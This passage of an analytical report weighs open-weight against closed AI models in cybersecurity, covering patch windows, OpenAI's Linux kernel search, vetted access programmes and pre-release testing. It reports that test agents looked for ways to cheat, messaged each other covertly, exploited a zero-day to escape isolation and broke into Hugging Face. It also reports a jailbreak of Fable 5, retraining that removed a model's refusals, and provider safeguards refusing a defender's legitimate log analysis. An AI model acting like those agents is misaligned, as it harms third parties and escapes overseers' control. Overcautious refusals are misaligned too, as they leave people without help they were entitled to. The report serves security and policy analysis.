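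| Discovery to patch | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 43 days | 103 days | 163 days | 193 days |
| 90 days | −30 days | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 150 days | −90 days | −30 days | 30 days | 60 days |

A negative number means that attackers could find the flaw with an open-weight model before a patch exists. With a four-month lag, the 60-day queue delays the patch from a month before attackers could find the flaw this way to a month after.

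Such queues are likely, given how few of Anthropic's findings maintainers had fixed by November. Zorz writes that the slow steps now come after discovery, when people must sort and confirm the reports, coordinate disclosure and fix the code. Software users have a similar problem. According to ProjectDiscovery research reported by Help Net Security, nearly half of the security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or postpone findings without fully checking them because they lack time.

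In this calculation, cutting a day from the repair time widens the window by exactly as much as adding a day to the lag. More maintainers or better reports would therefore widen it, just as withholding a model would.

### When the patch gives the flaw away

The assumption that a patch reveals nothing is the weakest of the four. The fix for CVE-2026-98432, for instance, replaced an instruction that frees a piece of memory immediately with one that waits until every part of the kernel has finished reading it. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see which memory the kernel was freeing too soon, without searching millions of lines of code for an error that might not be there.

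The attacker still has to write the exploit, and a less capable model may be able to do that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects this to happen within the next few years. CrowdStrike's annual threat report (2026) found that China-linked groups had already exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a proof of concept being published. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates the flaw. It gives an attacker more than a patch does, so an attacker with only the patch would probably need more than 24 hours.

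If freely available models can turn a patch into an exploit in, say, a week, the useful window in the example runs from day 90 to day 97, whatever the capability lag. An administrator who takes three months to install the patch is exposed for nearly all of that time. Restricting the newest closed model still helps before the patch, because it makes the flaw harder for others to find. After the patch, the late administrator's safety depends on how hard the exploit is to write and whether anyone chooses to attack.

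In July, open-weight models still had trouble turning patches into working exploits. K3 completed none in ExploitBench, even though it had the patches. But that benchmark targets Chrome's V8, which is unusually hard to exploit, so many other programs will have been easier targets. A few weeks later, Anthropic's staff reported that GLM-5.3 had produced complete exploits.

Maintainers have no good way to avoid this, because they must publish a patch to protect anyone. They can prepare the distributions in advance so that all of them release the fix on the same day, but that did not happen with CVE-2026-98432.

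### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The patch-window calculation also assumes that nobody else finds the flaw. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026, which produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, suggests that this assumption is risky. The system of AI agents used in the search also wrote a patch for each flaw, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The flaws help only someone who already has an account on the machine and do not by themselves give access from the internet, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026).

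The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. One group of agents selected the roughly 7 percent that matters for security and that an ordinary user can reach. A second group identified 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours. The system built 1,169 working exploits from the most promising of these. Many of the exploits relied on the same flaw as another exploit, so together they covered 948 distinct flaws.

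OpenAI's staff checked the exploits and patches before sending anything to the maintainers. They had reason to, because 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed in an early run had taken control through an unknown flaw other than the one they were supposed to use. Those 20 were counted in error, but they also suggest that the kernel contained many flaws, since agents looking for one kept running into others.

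TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads like "guerilla marketing" for an unreleased model. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a large number, and it kept the technical details of the new attack techniques private. But maintainers can test the patches, so the main result is easier to check than most companies' claims about their models.

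Other people had apparently found many of the same flaws. By the time OpenAI finished its ten days of work, 403 of them, or about 43 percent of the total, were already patched in the main version of Linux (61), had patches in preparation (43) or were under public discussion (299). Infobae attributes this progress to the Linux maintainers working on their own.

The figure may overstate the overlap. Help Net Security, Infobae and TechRadar count the patched flaws among OpenAI's 948, but Hackaday describes more than 100 patched flaws as "other" bugs that other contributors had repaired. If Hackaday is right, the numbers show that many people were searching the kernel, but not that they found the same flaws. Even if the other three outlets are right, OpenAI's own reports could have started some of the public discussions. The share of independent rediscoveries is therefore probably below 43 percent,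 and the published numbers do not give a reliable minimum.

Still, even a much smaller overlap would reduce how long anyone can expect a flaw to stay secret. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When flaws could last that long, someone who kept one private could reasonably hope that nobody else would find it. If someone else had found one in five of OpenAI's flaws within ten days, a secret list of 948 would have contained about 190 that another person, perhaps a maintainer or an attacker, already knew.

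These other finders did not necessarily use open-weight models, and the comparison with OpenAI's earlier work suggests that such models would have missed most of the flaws. In June, a previous OpenAI model produced 24 exploits of this kind. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol found less than a fifth of October's total (fewer than 190), even though the kernel had received three fewer months of repairs. Part of the increase may come from better tools or more computing power. But if open-weight models were four to seven months behind in October, their closest counterparts were closed models from March to June, at the low end of that progression.

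The same estimate implies that an open-weight model could match OpenAI's October model between about February and May 2027, or later if the lag is counted from the model's eventual public release. Some of the kernel flaws OpenAI found will become public before then, because every kernel patch is public. Taking this into account, OpenAI advises administrators to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account can take full control of any system without the latest patches.

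### What DeepSeek's model added for Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that the company calls Vapor Panda and links to China. The group used ARTEX with DeepSeek's model and another commercial one, and hardly needed new flaws for its October attacks. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX control server directed attacks in at least 14 countries on more than 200 targets, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

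CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company also told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140. That number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, so nine is the safer figure for the damage. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the early press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

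A human chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a copy of the mail server's directory from 2022. The copy contained keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agents used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. They then reached the internal network using another key, which the operator said came from a leak in May 2024. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the campaign's techniques as familiar, and a skilled person could have used the same keys without AI.

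The agents mainly increased the amount of work the group could do. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, so the higher rate does not make the group almost 40 times as effective. But the agents could try several routes into an organisation at once and switch to another when one failed. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike thinks this probably lets one operator attack more targets, with a wider range of techniques, than manual work would allow. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI before, and the group's list of targets had grown.

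A smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America followed a similar pattern. The attackers broke in by hand, then installed a program through which a language model could send commands. After that, copying passwords from several machines, moving between them and exporting a database took less than an hour, according to Kaspersky, the security company that investigated. iTnews reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in control.

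It is hard to say how much of the gain came from DeepSeek's model and how much from ARTEX, which divided the work among agents and kept a shared record of what they learned. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, DeepSeek's model and ARTEX clearly let the group attack more organisations than it could have without AI. But the model may have added little over an earlier open-weight one, because attacks using old keys and familiar techniques do not require the best model available.

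How an open-weight model compares with a closed one depends on whether the closed model's provider would have noticed the misuse. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, and the operator's instructions included extracting administrators' passwords. A provider that monitored its accounts would have had a good chance of catching this and could then have cut the group off, at least until it opened or stole another account.

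The publication of DeepSeek's weights helped the attackers only if they, or a hosting company that did not monitor them, were running a copy. If they were instead using the service through which DeepSeek sells access to its models, DeepSeek could have monitored them as any closed provider could. Help Net Security's account does not make clear which they used. CrowdStrike could read the agents' transcripts because the attackers' control server intermittently exposed them, a mistake that the next group may not make.

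## Vetted access to closed models, and the defenders it leaves out

Control over accounts, which might have stopped Vapor Panda, also lets a provider give trusted customers help that it refuses to everyone else. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which it started in April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI does it through Trusted Access, now part of its Daybreak range of security products.

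### Who gets in, and what they get

Anthropic chooses Glasswing's members mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. The project began with a group of launch partners and, according to Anthropic, more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

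Daybreak takes applications from companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills, the defensive work they want to do and the account they will use, and for information that helps to verify them. It then considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. These were the levels of access in late November 2026:

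| | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to | Any customer | Individuals and organisations | Approved businesses, not individuals |
| Intended work | Writing and reviewing secure code | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attacks to test security, research into new flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
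| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a further approval |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May, using a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered a tool for detecting vulnerable versions instead. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers could use, would do that too. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

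OpenAI continued to block even vetted users from using GPT-5.5 for credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. But it is easier to check who a customer is than whether a particular server belongs to them. OpenAI's rules make customers responsible for testing only systems they have permission to test, so the arrangement depends partly on trust and on monitoring afterwards.

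Both companies keep records for that purpose. Anthropic stores customer data from Claude Fable 5, a public model it released in June, for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, but approval for Daybreak does not include it. GPT-6 Cyber customers must also send their requests from internet addresses they registered in advance.

The provider withdraws access by restoring the standard safeguards on an account or closing the account. A customer's administrator can also switch Daybreak off for an employee.

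### What Glasswing found and what got repaired

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026. Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

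The Firefox result is the strongest of the three because the flaws had been fixed. The number of flaws was also over ten times what Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may reflect a longer or better organised search, since the update does not compare the effort that went into each. For Cloudflare and for the partners as a whole, Anthropic reported how many flaws were found but not how many were repaired. It reasonably withheld the details because publishing them would have helped attackers, but this meant outsiders could not check the total.

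Anthropic gave a fuller account of a separate project, its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source programs. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. This is what had happened to that more serious group by 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
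| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Described in a public advisory | 65 |

The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive findings directly. The flaws the model reported usually existed, but it often overrated their severity. Only 62 percent of the reports checked turned out to be high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to the whole list and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The prediction will be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

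Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said that most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure limit and that it had probably missed some patches, but it also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The company expected many more patches soon, and many arrived. But because new reports kept coming, maintainers had still patched only one in eight by November, this time counting flaws of all severities.

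Anthropic also says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can't include flaws that are still unpatched.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The disclosure rules explain some of the missing detail, and the Firefox case is a good reason to think the model was useful. But Schneier is right that the headline total does not show how much safer anyone had become.

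Access to a less capable but generally available model may have led to more repairs. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code, though those flaws may have been less serious. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software, which meant they didn't have to wait for volunteers or arrange an embargo.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the load on volunteers by sending patches along with reports. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, Patch the Planet, which the company runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, had covered 41 open-source projects and produced 858 findings and 263 patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of those patches. OpenAI reported these figures about its own programme, as Anthropic did, but an accepted patch is better evidence of a repair than a finding is.

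### The June ban on foreign nationals

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

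The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Vetting organisations for access to Mythos 5 did not solve this problem, because an approved American bank could still have a Canadian engineer using the model.

Researchers at Amazon had set off the dispute by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

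If that is correct, the jailbreak added very little risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government's reasoning is hard to assess because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

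Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Even then, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

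The interruption probably did little harm to Glasswing's repair work, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and partners could presumably continue using Mythos Preview. But the interruption showed that a defender can lose a closed model overnight without having misused it. No such order could have taken Kimi K2.7 away from defenders or attackers who had already downloaded it.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 already refused many requests because Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some that were probably innocent. This safety margin means that a small jailbreak is likely to expose only harmless behaviour, but also that honest users face refusals every day.

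### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Less than two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Hugging Face needed help with an attack. Neither it nor OpenAI yet knew that the attack had come from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software, and had turned off the classifiers that customers would face to measure the models' full capability. According to OpenAI, a research model that it never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

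The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that stores packages for other machines. Some agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory to leave each other messages, then exploited a zero-day in it to reach the internet.

On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset built to exploit how Hugging Face processes datasets. When Hugging Face's server opened it, the server returned some of its private files, including credentials. A second flaw let agents run commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of the production machines that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

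*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation, carried out for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted the answers. The counts are approximate because the METR team had six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and let OpenAI redact confidential material.

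Vetted access could not have prevented any of this, because it governs customers and the attacker was the provider. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, which may be true, but those safeguards were off. It did not connect its tests with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

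### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's own AI tools had flagged the intrusion by linking suspicious signals across its systems, leaving staff with more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. When staff submitted the logs to leading models through commercial services, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the requests were blocked because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

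The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's new classifier may have contributed to the refusals, but there is no evidence that it did, and Opus was a separate model.

Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had no part in the attack, and ran it on its own machines to investigate. The company says AI analysis let it work out in hours, rather than the usual days, the order of events, which credentials the attackers had touched and which actions were only decoys. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later report in which the company says open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the code the agents had encrypted.

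David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He has a point about marginal risk, because an attacker refused by Claude could have used GLM-5.2 just as Hugging Face did. But a provider can relax the limits for an investigator it knows without lifting them for everyone.

### Open weights or faster vetting

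OpenAI already had a programme for this kind of work. From May, approved users of GPT-5.5 could get help with malware analysis, and Daybreak Blue now also lists incident response. If Hugging Face had been approved before July, a closed model would probably have done much of the analysis. Some requests might still have failed, because the logs recorded credential theft and other activities that OpenAI continued to block.

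OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into the programme, one day after connecting its own tests with the attack. So vetting can be quick when the provider has a strong reason to hurry, but OpenAI would have no such reason to hurry for an ordinary applicant in the middle of an attack. Even a one-day wait is long when agents are working through the night, so defenders need to be approved before an emergency.

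The refusals therefore show a need for earlier vetting and better classifiers, but not that only open-weight models could meet defenders' needs. Hugging Face did not claim this either. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure.

There are better reasons for that advice than the refusals. The logs contained live credentials, which stayed in-house because Hugging Face analysed the logs itself. Using a vetted account would still have sent the credentials to another company, which might have stored them. Hugging Face also didn't know whose model had attacked it. If it had used OpenAI's service, it would have been sending its evidence to the company responsible. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agents sooner, but an investigator should not have to rely on a suspect.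 After the events of June, customers also couldn't be sure that a particular closed model would be available on the day of an attack.

A closed provider could address some of these concerns by installing its model on a customer's own machines under licence. The provider would then be less able to monitor use, and a thief could copy the weights. Most defenders can currently run only open-weight models themselves.

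The case is a weaker argument for publishing more capable models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but was good enough, because reading logs takes less skill than finding a zero-day. Once GLM-5.2 was public, Hugging Face could have done this work even if no developer had released another open-weight model. Hugging Face might need a stronger model against a future attacker that hides its tracks better.

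Hugging Face is also an unusually well-equipped victim. Its business is based on open models, and it had the staff and hardware to run a large one at short notice. A small hospital would probably have to rent GLM-5.2 from a cloud company. That would avoid the refusals if the host added none of its own, but the hospital would still be sending its data to an outside company.

### The price of keeping the circle small

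Glasswing has only about 200 members, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Choosing members by the number of people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, and a small water company benefits if its software supplier is a member. But the supplier will not find mistakes in how the water company has set up its own network, or help it investigate a break-in. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face through flaws in Hugging Face's own data-processing system.

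Individuals are at a disadvantage in Daybreak too. They can apply for Blue but not Red, and only Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher therefore gets less help from OpenAI's newer models than a large company does, even if the researcher is better at finding flaws.

Both providers have tried to widen access. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak use over six months for local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, and plans to offer Mythos-level abilities through the program for specific tasks. It has also given qualifying security teams the scanning tools that Glasswing's partners used. Subsidies lower the cost of access, but a volunteer maintainer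 with a queue of 300 reports also needs time to work through them.

Wider access makes leaks more likely. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 39 percent with 50 members and 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but the agents found 14 working credentials in a public dataset, which shows how carelessly people treat credentials. OpenAI requires vetted users to have logins that resist phishing, and forbids them to resell or pass on their access. If a leak happens anyway, the provider can limit the damage by closing the account.

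Vetted access also leaves defenders dependent on two companies and on the government that regulates them. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and customers will have to move to another model. In response to the risk of another sudden ban, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared standard for judging jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Such a standard would make government decisions more predictable, but governments would not have to follow it.

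Despite these drawbacks, vetted access gave some defenders a short head start. Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview in April. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's own staff compared to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was probably much less reliable, so the partners' advantage did not end with its release. Mozilla had used the time well because it could fix flaws in its own browser as fast as it found them. Early access was worth much less to volunteer projects that still had hundreds of reports waiting.

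## What a developer can do before it publishes weights

An open-weight developer has to take precautions before it publishes a model. It can test how dangerous the model could become in an attacker's hands, weaken the model's offensive cyber skills, warn the maintainers of vulnerable software, or delay releasing the weights and, if necessary, withhold them permanently. Between August 2025 and December 2026, open-weight developers tried or promised each of these measures.

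### Testing what an attacker could turn the model into

Most safety tests evaluate the model the developer intends to release, although attackers can retrain it. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained the model to see how much harm an attacker could do by retraining it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward as the model attempts many tasks. In one round, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and with some tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

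For the cyber test, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string, often by breaking into a program. The team let the model use common hacking tools and a web browser but blocked sites that contained the solutions. It then tested the model on professional-level puzzles the model had not seen and on five simulated networks.

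The training made little difference. The model's score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Other techniques, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching downloaded code, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

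OpenAI rates a model "High" in cyber if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach that level. OpenAI then published the weights.

That conclusion was reasonable in 2025, but the study's explanation suggests it would not hold for later models. gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as misjudging time limits, using tools clumsily and giving up on good ideas too soon. A model that gets better at long tasks in general should therefore also get better at hacking. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten runs.

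Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's V8 in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The two models were about equally reliable, at least on this task, so GLM-5.3 looks closer to Mythos Preview here than it does on Epoch's broader cyber index.

GLM-5.3 also shows how hard it is to choose the training budget for a worst-case test. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular kinds of task. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. On ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, while GLM-5.2 had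 solved 29. Z.ai announced these results about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 that used only a little extra training would have badly underestimated how capable the model could become.

Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers, though a government might. How much retraining can improve a model also depends on how thoroughly the developer has already trained it. OpenAI expected no dramatic gains from retraining gpt-oss because it had already given the model extensive reinforcement learning. It also acknowledged gaps in the test, including that the training data contained no real zero-days and that the scaffold was simple.

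Developers do not seem to have published a similar study of any 2026 model. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, a competitor's model, which it carried out after the weights were public. The researchers edited the weights to weaken the model's refusals and found that it could still do most of its normal work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that testing before release has to be especially good for open models because nobody can recall them. Such tests do not hurt defenders unless they delay a useful model. A small developer may not be able to afford them, since it has to spend about as much as the attacker it is worried about.

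### Removing offensive skills

If a test shows that a model is too dangerous, the developer can try to make it less capable. It can leave material about attacks out of the training data, or train the finished model to do badly at them. Leaving the material out should be harder to undo, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, whereas a model that never learned how would need further training.

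The gpt-oss study's evidence on filtering comes from biology and is discouraging. OpenAI filtered out material on hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved, after training o4-mini not to refuse. The two models scored about the same on biology. Halving a dataset is a weak form of filtering, because the remaining half may teach much the same things, so stricter filtering might still work. Wallace and colleagues also saw some reason for hope, because if less biology data did little harm to the model's ability, an attacker might gain little by adding more. But they listed restoring the filtered documents as one way an attacker might get more capability from the model than they had.

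Filtering is probably harder in cybersecurity. A model learns to find software flaws partly by learning to program, so a developer that wants to sell a coding model can't filter out the code. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than expected as the company expanded post-training, though it did not disclose in the model card how much of that training consisted of security tasks. An attacker who wants to restore knowledge removed by filtering can also find much of it in public vulnerability reports and solutions to old security puzzles.

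Some researchers have tried to make models resist later retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why such defences erode as training continues, describes two ways they could succeed. The retrained model might still refuse harmful requests, or it might comply but lose so much general ability that it is useless. But the attacker chooses the data, the training method and the number of training steps, and can try two thousand steps if a defence survives one thousand. The study is about making models comply with harmful requests, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether a removed cyber skill would stay removed.

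Tencent and Moonshot have tried to weaken their models' offensive skills. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. They report that recent Chinese models are better at defence and worse at attack, but give no scores and do not explain the method. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though no method could eliminate the risk.

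A convincing test would compare each model's scores before and after the reduction, then retrain the reduced model as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss. If a million dollars' worth of training brought the skill back, the reduction would stop only attackers with less money. That could still be worthwhile, because novices and small criminal groups probably far outnumber attackers who can afford to retrain a large model.

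### Whether attack and defence can be separated

A model can be worse at attack but better at defence only if the two skills are at least partly separate. Z.ai's benchmark results provide some evidence that they are. Z.ai uses CyberGym to test how well a model finds vulnerabilities, while ExploitBench measures progress towards a working exploit.

| Model | CyberGym (percent) | ExploitBench (percent) |
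|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 |

The four models' scores span about 7 points on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and 52 points on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but less than half as high on ExploitBench. So a model can be useful for finding flaws without being very good at exploiting them, at least in a browser engine. CyberGym may now be too easy to separate strong models, which could explain part of the contrast.

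These scores do not show that a developer can remove a model's existing ability to exploit flaws. Kimi K3 scored low because it had never become good at exploitation. GLM-5.2 also scored low until Z.ai trained the same base model further.

Defenders also need some offensive skill. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and serious, which helps maintainers decide what to repair first. In OpenAI's search of Linux, agents wrote exploits partly for this reason. Security testers also need exploits to check whether a company's defences work. Hugging Face's staff had to understand the attackers' code to investigate the break-in, and a model that cannot write exploits may be worse at understanding such code.

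The most promising compromise is probably to keep a model's ability to find, explain and patch flaws while limiting its ability to build reliable exploits. Maintainers could still use the model to examine unfamiliar code and suggest repairs, but they would have to confirm serious findings with another tool. The restriction would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, because experts could write the exploits by hand.

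Attackers can keep using older models. Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month, and Kimi K3 is still available. The reductions in Hy4 and K3.1 Pro therefore take nothing away from attackers who already have the older models. The reductions could slow the growth of offensive ability in open models, which would lengthen the patch window, but only if other open developers did the same.

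### Z.ai's warnings before GLM-5.3

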